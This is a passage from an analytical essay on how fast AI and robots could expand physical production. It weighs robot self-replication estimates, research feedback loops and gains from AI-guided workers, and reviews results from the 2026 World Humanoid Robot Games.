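The correction for haste is better founded, though its size is doubtful. According to the note, doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks, 50 times faster than now. But a factory finished in two months could still contribute within the five, which would require a speed-up of only 6 to 12 times. Even China's fastest factory construction takes longer than five months, so new factories still could not keep up with that doubling time. For a while, car plants and other existing factories could switch to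 making robots, which would let robot numbers grow faster than the capital used to make them.

After lengthening the estimate to one or two years, Forethought shortens it again by assuming that half of a robot's cost pays for human thinking, which AI would make almost free. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply a smaller share, about a third of GDP. Using a third would shorten the estimate to 8 to 16 months, instead of 6 to 12.

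A deeper problem is that the $240,000 figure values the robot's work while labour is scarce. The first capable robots could earn that much by filling vacancies, and their owners could use the money to buy more robots. But as robots multiplied, the price of their labour would fall, and motors, machine tools and refined metals would become scarce instead. A robot's earnings would then be a poor guide to how many robots it could build. The first method avoids most of this problem by measuring capital directly, and Forethought gives it more weight.

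The note's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The appendix also gives doubling times of about two years for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. Manufacturers of these products could draw on the rest of the economy for materials, machines and workers, so the products are a better guide to how fast robots could multiply at first than to how fast an entire industrial base could. Given the building delays and the missing mines and power stations, two to four years seems easier to defend than one. Even that would be extraordinary, since doubling in three years means growth of 26 per cent a year.

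### Why each doubling might come sooner

If robots never improved, their number would grow at a constant rate. Forethought argues that the rate would rise because production gets cheaper with practice. If a robot takes half as much labour and capital to make, the same number of robots can make twice as many new ones, and the growth rate doubles.

Economists describe such gains with experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount ever produced. The relevant measure here is how many times that total must double before the cost halves. Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots, so it collected figures for other sectors.

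| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Chemical industries | 1–10 |
| Energy industries | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |

From these, Forethought judges that robots would need one to five doublings. Solar panels fall inside that range, with about one halving in price for every two doublings in installed capacity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that their price has dropped more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold.

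If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the one before. The next table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take.

| First doubling takes | No improvement | Cost halves every 5 doublings | Every 3 | Every 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 5.8 years | 4.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 17.4 years | 13.1 years | 6.0 years |

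The starting speed matters at least as much as the experience curve. If the first doubling takes three years, robots need more than a decade to multiply a thousandfold under the middle assumption, even if invention faces no obstacles.

Experience curves measure cost, and a cheaper factory isn't always quicker to build, because concrete still has to set and engineers still have to calibrate machines. Forethought accepts the related objection that one type of capital with a poor experience curve could hold back the rest if nothing can replace it. This is the weak-link argument applied to equipment instead of workers.

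### How short the doubling time could become

Forethought uses biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robot populations could double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are far too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days in good conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, probably with very small machines, since small things are faster to build.

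Flies and rats show that something with a brain can copy itself that fast. But they eat material that other organisms have already assembled, and they make only more flies and rats. A robot economy would have to smelt metal, purify silicon and build many thousands of different parts. Forethought suggests that simple replicators could multiply first and then build more complex machines, but nobody has designed such a system. The analogy gives a limit on what physics might allow, but it is weak evidence about what engineers could achieve.

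A separate calculation tests whether robots would run out of energy before they became that fast. If 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots that each used 100 watts, like a human body, there could be 10^14 of them, a billion times the number of humanoids ever made. If the doubling time halved with every three doublings of production, a billionfold increase in production would cut it a thousandfold, from a year to a few hours.

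But most of that billionfold increase comes from starting with so few humanoids. Factories, mines and power grids must multiply too, and they are already large. The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so capturing 5 per cent of sunlight, or 10^16 watts, would let energy use grow only about 500-fold. If the whole industrial base grew in step with its energy use, a 500-fold expansion would cut a one-year doubling time to nearly seven weeks, or to about three and a half months if the cost halved only every five doublings. Either would still be very fast, but even the faster rate only matches how quickly a rat population can double, and growth would be close to its energy limit by then.

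### A second loop through research

Robots and factories form one feedback loop, and research can form another. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1966 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". A simple equation shows what this requires. If a technology X improves at the rate

dX/dt = c × X^p,

its growth slows when p is below 1 and stays constant when p equals 1. When p is above 1, growth accelerates and X becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. That date can be distant. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year, it arrives after 20 years when p is 1.5 but after 100 years when p is 1.1.

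Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to an economy with several research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Better chips help software researchers, better software helps chip designers, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. But new ideas also become harder to find. Growth explodes if the technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome these diminishing returns. In their simulation, a singularity follows within six years when AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors.

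Davidson, Halperin and colleagues restate the condition in terms of money in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same work. Each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. Automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough to meet this condition, and automating 8 per cent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

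The 13 per cent and six-year figures both come from a model with an elasticity of substitution of 1, in which a shortage of electricians or machine tools can't stop growth. So the simulation can't show whether robots or factories would be a limit. Davidson and colleagues say that the six-year case leaves out bottlenecks, and they call their analysis "a statement about possibility".

They study bottlenecks elsewhere in the paper and find that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. That condition is close to Jones and Tonetti's, so the two groups mostly disagree about how fast automation will happen.

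### Copying a factory and copying a discovery

Both loops depend on how much output rises when an economy doubles its inputs, which differs between production and research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling all the labour, capital and land used to make goods at least doubles output, since producers can do the same thing twice. But two research teams that do the same work may produce no more than one, because a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing to the first.

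More researchers therefore help only if they can divide a problem into parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory build robots faster or more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them run more tests at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology.

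Whether automated research leads to an explosion then depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard models hold. If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, an explosion still comes, but later. If they only keep up with ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate. Nobody has measured which case applies. AI researchers can share notes and code far more easily than people can, so Trammell expects a large but limited one-off gain.

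This is less of a problem for the industrial loop than for the research loop, because a factory that copies itself needs no new ideas. With a fixed design and a three-year doubling time, 30 years of copying would still multiply output a thousandfold, provided that supplies of ore, energy and land kept up. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* also gives the most physical loop the best odds. It puts the chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating at about 50 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for producing more chips, though these figures are judgements rather than measurements.

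Trammell's objection is a bigger problem for acceleration. Solar capacity has taken about three years per doubling since 1976, so engineers have had about three years to test each round of improvements before output doubled again. If robots doubled every year, engineers would have only one year, and if robots doubled every month, they would have hardly any time. They would have more robots to experiment on, but tests that must be done in sequence would take just as long. The experience curve could then flatten, and acceleration depends on that curve to shorten each doubling.

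The objection also applies before robots start building robots. Someone first has to invent a robot that can do nearly all the work of a mine, a foundry and an assembly line. Extra AI researchers can speed up that invention only to the extent that they avoid duplicating one another's work and waiting for the same tests.

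## The view that gains come first through people and existing machines

AI could raise physical output before any robot can run a foundry. Factories, building sites and laboratories already have workers and machines, and AI could help people get more out of both. Some researchers who expect such gains think output could rise tenfold, while others think it will rise only as fast as organisations change their habits.

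### AI as foreman

Forethought calls the first stage of an industrial explosion AI-directed human labour. Workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch and advise each of them as they worked. If a technician in a battery plant loaded a roll of foil at a slight angle, the AI could warn her through an earpiece before the machine jammed. AI would also use the recordings to improve whole factories and would coordinate large projects, changing the plan as the work went on.

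Forethought estimates the one-time gain by multiplying a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for more people in manual jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to about 10.

The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies within a firm. In one study, mostly of manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. At that rate, a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the average, and a second study implies 1.9 times. But only about one worker in 700 is that good. The best welders outperform the average partly because they know things AI could teach others, such as which joint to weld first, but also because of their steadiness, strength and years of practice. On an assembly line, the conveyor also sets the pace, so a faster worker mostly waits longer for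 the next part.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can teach hands-on skills. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks without human help. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it let them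 watch someone do the work.

This is discouraging for Forethought's estimate but doesn't refute it. The participants had to ask for help, whereas Forethought imagines AI that watches all the time and speaks up unprompted. Models have also improved a lot since summer 2025, and the trial measured whether novices could finish a task, not how much experienced workers produce in an hour. There is little other evidence. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) notes that studies of AI assistance typically look at desk work, and that research on helping factory workers fix production lines is an exception.

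### Why some factories produce more than others

The threefold gain for firms is the largest factor. Forethought's estimate assumes that AI raises the average firm's productivity by two standard deviations. It goes no higher because AI can't quickly replace old equipment. The studies it uses imply gains of between 1.7 and 3.7 times.

The low end looks like the better guide. In a typical US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a plant that improved by two standard deviations would make 1.7 times as much as before. For that improvement to triple output, the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles would have to be about four. Output per worker does differ by a factor of four, but plants with more machinery also have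 higher output per worker, and better management doesn't supply machinery.

The size of the gaps is also uncertain. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the figures that US plants originally reported with the cleaned version that economists commonly use, and found far more variation in the originals. If some of that variation comes from reporting errors, managers can't close that part of the gap. But cleaning could equally remove real differences.

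An experiment in India shows that some of the knowledge transfers. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen textile plants and compared them with a control group. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, through better quality, greater efficiency and smaller inventories. The firms had not made the changes before mainly because they lacked information. AI could offer similar advice to every factory at very little cost. However, it would take seven successive gains of 17 per cent to triple output.

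For its last factor, Forethought assumes that AI takes over office work and that the people who did it move into manual jobs, doubling the manual workforce. But twice as many workers won't produce twice as much with the same machines. If the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 0.5, as in the earlier two-task example, output rises by a third. Running machines at night would add more, but only where they now stand idle.

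| Factor | Forethought | More cautious figure | Basis for the cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.5 | Low end of Forethought's range |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 | Gaps between plants with the same inputs |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.3 | No extra machines |
| Total | 12 | 3.3 | |

Even 3.3 may be too high, because the first two factors overlap. A well-run firm is partly one that hires and trains good workers. Neither total allows for the extra steel and electricity that the factories would use. But AI might find methods that no firm uses today. If the 3.3-fold rise were spread over ten years, physical output would still grow by 13 per cent a year, compared with 26 per cent for a tenfold rise.

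### Specialised machines instead of humanoids

AI could also design new equipment for these factories. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that little of it will look human. He considers humanoids too costly, clumsy and slow for mass production, and notes that one robotic hand cost €110,000 in 2022. Most machines that move things in factories are simpler, and people don't generally call them robots.

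Drexler's example is a product that takes 1,000 movements to make. Suppose a general-purpose robot costs $100,000 and makes one movement a second. A thousand of them cost $100 million and together finish one product every second. Now suppose a chain of 1,000 simple devices does the same work, each making one movement and passing the product on. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain costs $1 million and finishes ten products a second. Per dollar, the chain makes 1,000 times as many products as the robots.

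That advantage depends on volume. The chain would make 315 million products a year if it ran day and night, and few products sell in such numbers. One robot could make about 31,500 a year. If buyers want fewer than about 315,000 a year, ten robots or fewer could meet the demand and would cost less than the chain, even excluding the cost of designing the chain. So the argument is convincing for screws and battery cells but not for ships or repairs. Drexler accepts that humanoids may be useful in places built for people, where the work calls for improvisation.

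Drexler expects AI to matter most in design, because a chain of specialised devices takes a lot of engineering. AI would design each machine from parts that existing machine tools and 3D printers can make, and software would then program those tools. Someone would still have to assemble the machine. He considers assembly one of the hardest steps to automate but also one of the least important, because a factory assembles each machine once and then runs it millions of times.

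This is reasonable for an economy that mainly makes consumer goods. In an industrial explosion, though, machines would be the main product and assembling them would be everyday work. Drexler answers that factories would then mass-produce the production machines too, with human help where necessary.

As an early sign, he cites a BBC report about a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. The arm would have pushed the robot's price to about $40,000, but the company says using AI in the engineering cut the cost to $1,000. However, the robot is a toy, and the claim rests on the company's own account.

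### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers a more general way to think about these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for instance, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much more intelligence would add. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and lists five things that would still limit what it could do.

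| Limit | Amodei's example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Tests in glassware that replace animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists can't choose between theories | Faster construction of a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems defy long-range prediction | Very little |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Better trial systems, new jurisdictions |
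| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

He thinks these limits dominate at first, and that intelligence gradually gets around most of them. He predicts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of such an AI arriving. He argues that more than half of progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

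Suppose a discovery takes ten experiments in a row, each needing three months to plan and three months to run. The project takes five years. If AI plans instantly, the pace only doubles. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to choose experiments so well that two are enough. Otherwise, a tenfold gain would require laboratories to run several times as many projects at once, with more benches, instruments and technicians. Amodei's prediction therefore depends on better choices of experiments or more equipment, in addition to faster thinking.

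The CRISPR story suggests that better choices are possible. But people could have made that discovery earlier, and such cases are easier to remember than good ideas that stalled for lack of data. Amodei's AI would also have to run laboratories, through robots or by directing people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes a 2025 study in which success at answering scientific questions did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory.

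Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. A critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei had already addressed this in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine.

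He is less confident about the economy than about science, because laws, habits and governments affect the economy more. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He stresses that this won't happen by default.

### How fast organisations can change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will depend less on what it can do than on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

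Their main example is medicine. If AI finds promising drugs much faster, the drugs will still need years of clinical trials. Sceptics tend to stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how trials could become quicker, for instance through simulated tests or reformed regulators. They criticise "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is a little unfair, since he names human constraints as one of his five limits and discusses trials at some length. The main difference is that he expects AI itself to wear down many of the obstacles within a few years, while they think people will have to reform institutions deliberately.

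The Indian textile study gives some support to both sides. Plants improved within a year once consultants showed them how. Yet good management had spread slowly between firms, and Bloom and colleagues (2011) found that many owners had not known about it or what it could do. Another draft of *Does Management Matter?* adds that, in the longer run, the ability and behaviour of chief executives also held firms back. An AI adviser can supply missing knowledge more easily than it can change a chief executive's ability or behaviour.

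New firms run by AI would not have a stubborn boss, and the rewards for starting one could be very large. In India, badly managed mills survived partly because the better ones had too few managers to expand. A company that could copy its AI manager could open a tenth factory without finding a tenth manager it trusted. Governments might also speed this up, since Forethought expects rival states to compete for the military technology that cheap physical labour would make possible.

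AI-run firms would still need permits, buildings and machines, and a new drug company would face the same trials as an old one. It is also unclear how well AI can manage a business, which is very open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Gwern.net's *'tech economics' directory* lists a 2026 report by Andon Labs on why a Gemini model lost money running a café. One café proves little, but a profitable AI-run factory would be much better evidence that new firms can get round slow organisations.

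### Where the views part

The views in this and the two previous sections lead to different expectations on four points. Some entries below are explicit predictions, and others follow from each view's assumptions.

| | Weak links | Robots building robots | AI directs people and designs machines | Organisations set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ability in unfamiliar places | Improves slowly, so people keep some physical jobs for decades | Eventually exceeds human ability at every task | Matters less at first, because large gains come before it | Capable robots still spread slowly |
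| Speed of robot production | More robots add little while essential tasks still need people | Doubles in about a year at first, then faster | Specialised machines matter more than humanoids | Depends on how fast buyers reorganise their work |
| Yield of factory automation | Each new task helps, but the remaining tasks limit the total | Becomes explosive once robots do nearly all the work | Large and early | Small until firms change how they work |
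| Hurrying experiments | New ideas keep getting harder to find | More robots and laboratories allow more tests at once | About ten times the progress in biology, but not a hundred | Depends on reforming trials and regulation |

Robot production may matter most before full automation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* models a US economy in which machines have replaced all human labour but use today's techniques. Energy output, which it treats as the best single measure of the economy's size, doubles in about four to five years. The modelled economy has more than 20 million robots, and the main limit on its growth is how fast it can expand power generation and the production of metals and machinery. If that is right, slow robot production could delay the start of an industrial explosion but would do little to slow one already under way.

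The views are closer on experiments. Forethought accepts that some technologies may not advance faster until an industrial explosion has supplied more equipment for testing them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* expects the likeliest limit in chips, robotics and biomedicine to be the number of experiments laboratories can run. Money and robots can relieve a shortage of equipment but not waiting time, and the two views differ over how much each contributes to the limit.

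## What humanoid robot competitions show about robot ability

These views differ partly on how soon robots will be able to work in places that nobody has arranged for them. Competitions offer some evidence, because many teams attempt the same tasks in public and can't edit out the failures. The largest is the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. The first Games, in August 2025, drew 280 teams and just over 500 robots (Wang and Dong, *Beijing games showcase robotics innovation*, 2025). The second Games, in August 2026, drew 666 teams and 2,056 robots, and the number of events rose from 26 to 51, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Thirty of the 51 events were sports and 21 were simulated jobs.

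Most of the detailed results come from Chinese state media, which also promote the Games heavily, as Reuters notes in a report on AsiaOne, *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026). The running times are fairly reliable, since foreign reporters also covered the races, but claims about what the robots are ready to do call for more caution.

### Faster than human sprinters

The track results below come from *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026). The last row shows a separate race, Beijing's April half marathon for humanoids.

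| Race | Best robot in 2025 | Best robot in 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| Half marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |

In a year, the winning robots became 2.3 to 3.2 times as fast, and the best standing high jump rose from 0.96 to 3.40 metres.

Robots don't tire as people do. The robot that won the 1,500 metres averaged 10.6 metres a second, slightly faster than the winner of the 400 metres. The human record pace for 1,500 metres is more than a fifth slower than for 400. Heat is a bigger problem for robots, especially in the hip joints over long distances. The half-marathon winner, Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, averaged 7 metres a second, based on its time in Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning'* (2026).

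Han Gang, an engineer at the centre that built the sprint champion, Tiangong Ultra, credits the gains to stronger joints, lighter materials, better control software and batteries that release energy faster, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Navigation also improved. In 2025 Tiangong steered by watching the painted lines on the track, but in 2026 it located itself on a map, Han told Beijing News for *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026).

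Reports differ on how many events required robots to act without a human controller. Huawei, a technology partner of the Games, told Reuters that more than 40 per cent did. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) and People's Daily both say that every sport except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races required it, which would be 28 of the 51 events, or 55 per cent. Huawei's figure may actually describe the workplace contests, which allowed remote control and made up just over 40 per cent of the programme. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Intl robot games eye industrial adoption*, use the same "more than 40 percent" for those contests.

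The relay better shows what happens when a running robot also has to handle something. Zhang and colleagues write that only one team completed the 4 × 100 metres and reached the final, which it won in 4:11.44. A photo caption in Xinhuanet's *2026世界人形机器人运动会赛况* (2026) gives the winning time in the final as 2:20.79, so the longer time may belong to another race. Even the faster time averages 35 seconds a leg, four times as long as Tiangong took to run 100 metres alone. Human relay teams, by contrast, usually beat the sum of their runners' individual 100-metre times, because three of the four have a running start. A member of the winning team said that the baton exchange was one of the hardest parts, because large robots can easily collide on a track 2.1 metres wide.

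Many robots failed in simpler ways. Some collapsed when the starting gun fired. *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* (Randolph, 2026) reports that most of the sprinters on the opening day crashed into a padded wall after the finish, one caught fire, and a weightlifting robot hit the judges' table. Photographs in Geo News' *Faster, stronger, (occasionally) upright* (2026) show staff carrying another robot away on a stretcher.

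Tiangong's developers said the robots could stop safely in training, but that the wall was too close to the finish line for them to slow down in time. Their explanation is plausible given the average speed of 42 kilometres an hour, and few jobs would require a robot to run that fast. There were also impressive recoveries. In the 400 metres, a Tiangong tripped over a fallen rival, regained its balance and finished in 38.15 seconds, according to *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026).

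### Tongs, towels and engine valves

The workplace contests covered nine settings and required up to 30 minutes of continuous work. Cheng's *半小时内搬行李、补货、理床铺，机器人在酒店场景赛里“预上岗”* (2026) gives the organisers' description of the hotel tasks, and Voice of China's *向上攀登、向下扎根！这届人形机器人运动会精彩纷呈* (2026) gives their description of the shop and factory tasks.

| Contest | What the robot had to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
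| Hotel | Take two suitcases and two bags to a room by trolley and return the trolley; put out a towel, two bottles of water and two pairs of slippers; straighten the bed and clear away two dirty towels and a piece of rubbish | 30 minutes |
| Restaurant | Pick up two snacks with tongs, heat food in a microwave and pour a drink of at least 200 ml | 20 minutes |
| Home | Tidy up, take a wallet to the right place, and wash, hang and fold clothes, with an interruption to fetch a parcel | About 30 minutes |
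| Shop | Collect the goods on a receipt, refill a gap on the shelves and return two misplaced items | 20 minutes |
| Factory | Carry four boxes to shelves of different heights, sort loose and packaged parts, and fit valves into an engine's cylinder head | Not reported |
| Car charging | Plug in three cars in a row, or unplug them and put the cables back | 30 minutes |

These tasks are harder than they look. In the restaurant, a judge ordered a steamed bun and a dumpling aloud, and the robot had to find both in a heated cabinet. The rules did not let teams fix the tongs to the robot's hand, so it had to pick them up and squeeze with the right force. Then it had to turn the microwave's dial to five minutes. It lost points if it was off by more than a minute, and could lose points for spilling the drink. In the hotel, judges considered collisions and how smoothly the robot worked, and they gave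 more points for a towel hung flat than for a crumpled one. One student team found the real hotel's narrow corridors much harder than a mock-up.

More than 30 robots competed in the restaurant contest over two days, but few completed all three tasks. Many teams could not even pick up the tongs, a judge told Beijing Daily (*机器人配餐员现场闯三关*, 2026). The winner, a robot from the Chinese company Galbot, finished in 6 minutes 55 seconds without remote control.

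Galbot also won the home and shop contests. In the home contest, its robot scored 305 points against 15 other teams. Beiqing's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (2026), which reads like an advertisement for the company, calls that score close to full marks. To check for cheating, the judges made teams show the same skills again, with up to five attempts, and Galbot's robot passed on its first.

Press reports mostly give medals and a few winning times, so a completion rate is hard to establish for any of the 21 contests. Without that rate, a hotel or factory can learn little from one robot's success about how often an average robot would finish the job.

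A separate competition for robot hands had eight tasks, including weighing powder, connecting flexible cables, prying off bottle caps and picking up beans with tweezers. AgiBot's hand won seven of the eight golds. The other went to LinkerBot, whose hand drove 18 screws with a power tool in five minutes without human help. That is about one screw every 17 seconds, while a practised person with the same kind of tool would need a few seconds for each. Still, gripping and aiming a tool made for people is a more general skill than driving screws with a purpose-built machine.

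### Half marks for remote control

In the workplace contests, teams could let the robot act on its own or have a person control it from a distance, which is called teleoperation. The organisers halved the scores of teleoperated runs, so a teleoperated robot that earned 90 points received 45 and lost to an autonomous robot that earned 46. If two teams tied, the autonomous one ranked higher.

Even so, most teams chose remote control, according to Beiqing. Under this rule, a team should choose autonomy if it expects its robot to score more than half as much on its own as it would under a human operator. Most teams probably expected less than half, although some may not have finished their software. That may be changing, since a student competitor said in *“硅基帮手”迈出走向生活的第一步* (Yang, 2026) that more teams ran autonomously than in 2025.

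The rule also means that robots can win gold medals with different abilities. AgiBot's robot won the firefighting contest, in which it had to identify dangerous goods, close a valve and use an extinguisher weighing almost 5 kilograms. Ziniu News' *消防应急，图书馆整理…世界人形机器人运动会开赛，来看机器人如何拿金牌的* (2026) reports that an operator used a virtual-reality system to guide the robot with their own movements. If that run received only half marks, no autonomous rival can have earned more than half of the winner's raw score. The same model of robot won the library contest with software that made its own decisions, but the team had already prepared a precise map of the room.

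A remote-controlled firefighting robot could be very useful because it keeps people away from the fire. But it doesn't save much labour if every robot needs an operator, so the autonomous runs matter most for the growth argument.

### Why robots learn to run sooner than to fold laundry

Engineers teach robots to run mainly through reinforcement learning in simulation. A program tries movements on a virtual robot, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. For running, a simple reward might add points for each metre forward and subtract them for energy use and falls. The program gets this feedback many times a second, so it can learn from very small improvements. The virtual robot can also fall millions of times without damage.

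The team behind Tiangong Omni, which won the 400 metres for small robots, designed it to swing its arms like a person. In simulation, it instead ended up running with its hands close to its face, because swinging the arms quickly overheated the shoulder joints and wasted energy. Han gave this explanation to Global Times in *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026).

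Laundry is much less suited to this method. Engineers can easily reward a robot for a finished pile of folded shirts, but an untrained robot would almost never produce one by chance, and engineers would struggle to score every movement along the way. The simulator must also calculate how cloth bends, slips and catches on fingers. A running track is flat and its finish line is fixed, while a shirt changes shape as soon as the robot picks it up and may have a sleeve hidden under a towel. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung says that no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

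For tasks like this, developers often rely on recordings of robots handling real objects, which are slow to collect. At the end of the Games, the organisers released more than 2,500 hours of data from training and competition. A simulator with 4,000 virtual robots moving at normal speed would produce as many hours of running in under 40 minutes.

The difference seems to depend more on how easily a task can be simulated than on whether it is a sport. During the Games, a robot that Galbot had trained through millions of virtual rounds played tennis against people, which demands fast reactions to unpredictable shots. Tennis suits simulation fairly well because a ball's flight follows simple physics and the racket touches it only for an instant. Buttoning a shirt is much slower but harder to simulate, because it involves constant contact with a soft object. Better simulation of contact, or much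 cheaper real-world data, could therefore speed up progress on household and factory work quite suddenly.

The evidence doesn't allow a precise comparison of progress in running and handling. Robots ran the same distances in both years, but the organisers made the workplace tasks much more complex in 2026, so scores on those tasks can't be compared between years. The view that handling lags behind rests mostly on the judgement of people in the industry. Zhao Tongyang, the founder of the robot maker EngineAI, gave the whole industry 60 points out of 100 in an interview for Yicai's *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面，机器人离满分还有多远？* (2026). He said the other 40 were for delicate work that stays steady over long periods. An AgiBot engineer told Yicai that interrupted movements, misidentified objects and failed grasps were typical problems in the workplace contests.

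### When the object or the room changes

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, told Xinhua that weak generalisation is the biggest bottleneck for humanoids. He said that in controlled settings, models with enough training data can succeed almost 100 per cent of the time, but performance can fall sharply once the object or the surroundings change. Wang sells humanoids, so he has little reason to exaggerate this problem. Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, told Yang that autonomous robots did better in the preliminary rounds than many people had expected, but that a slight change in an object's material, softness or angle could still cause them to make mistakes.

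Small changes lower a robot's success rate so much partly because real jobs have many steps. If a job has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the job with probability p^20. The next table also shows the probability of completing the job if the robot can notice when a step fails and retry it once.

| Success at each step | Whole job, no second tries | Whole job, one second try per step |
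|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 80% | 1% | 44% |

Lowering the success rate of each step from 99 to 90 per cent cuts the success rate for the whole job from 82 to 12 per cent. A robot that can recover from its mistakes avoids nearly all of that drop, provided a second try is as likely to work as the first. It often won't be, because a robot that mistakes a transparent bottle for empty space will probably do so again. Some mistakes, such as spilling a drink, can't be undone.

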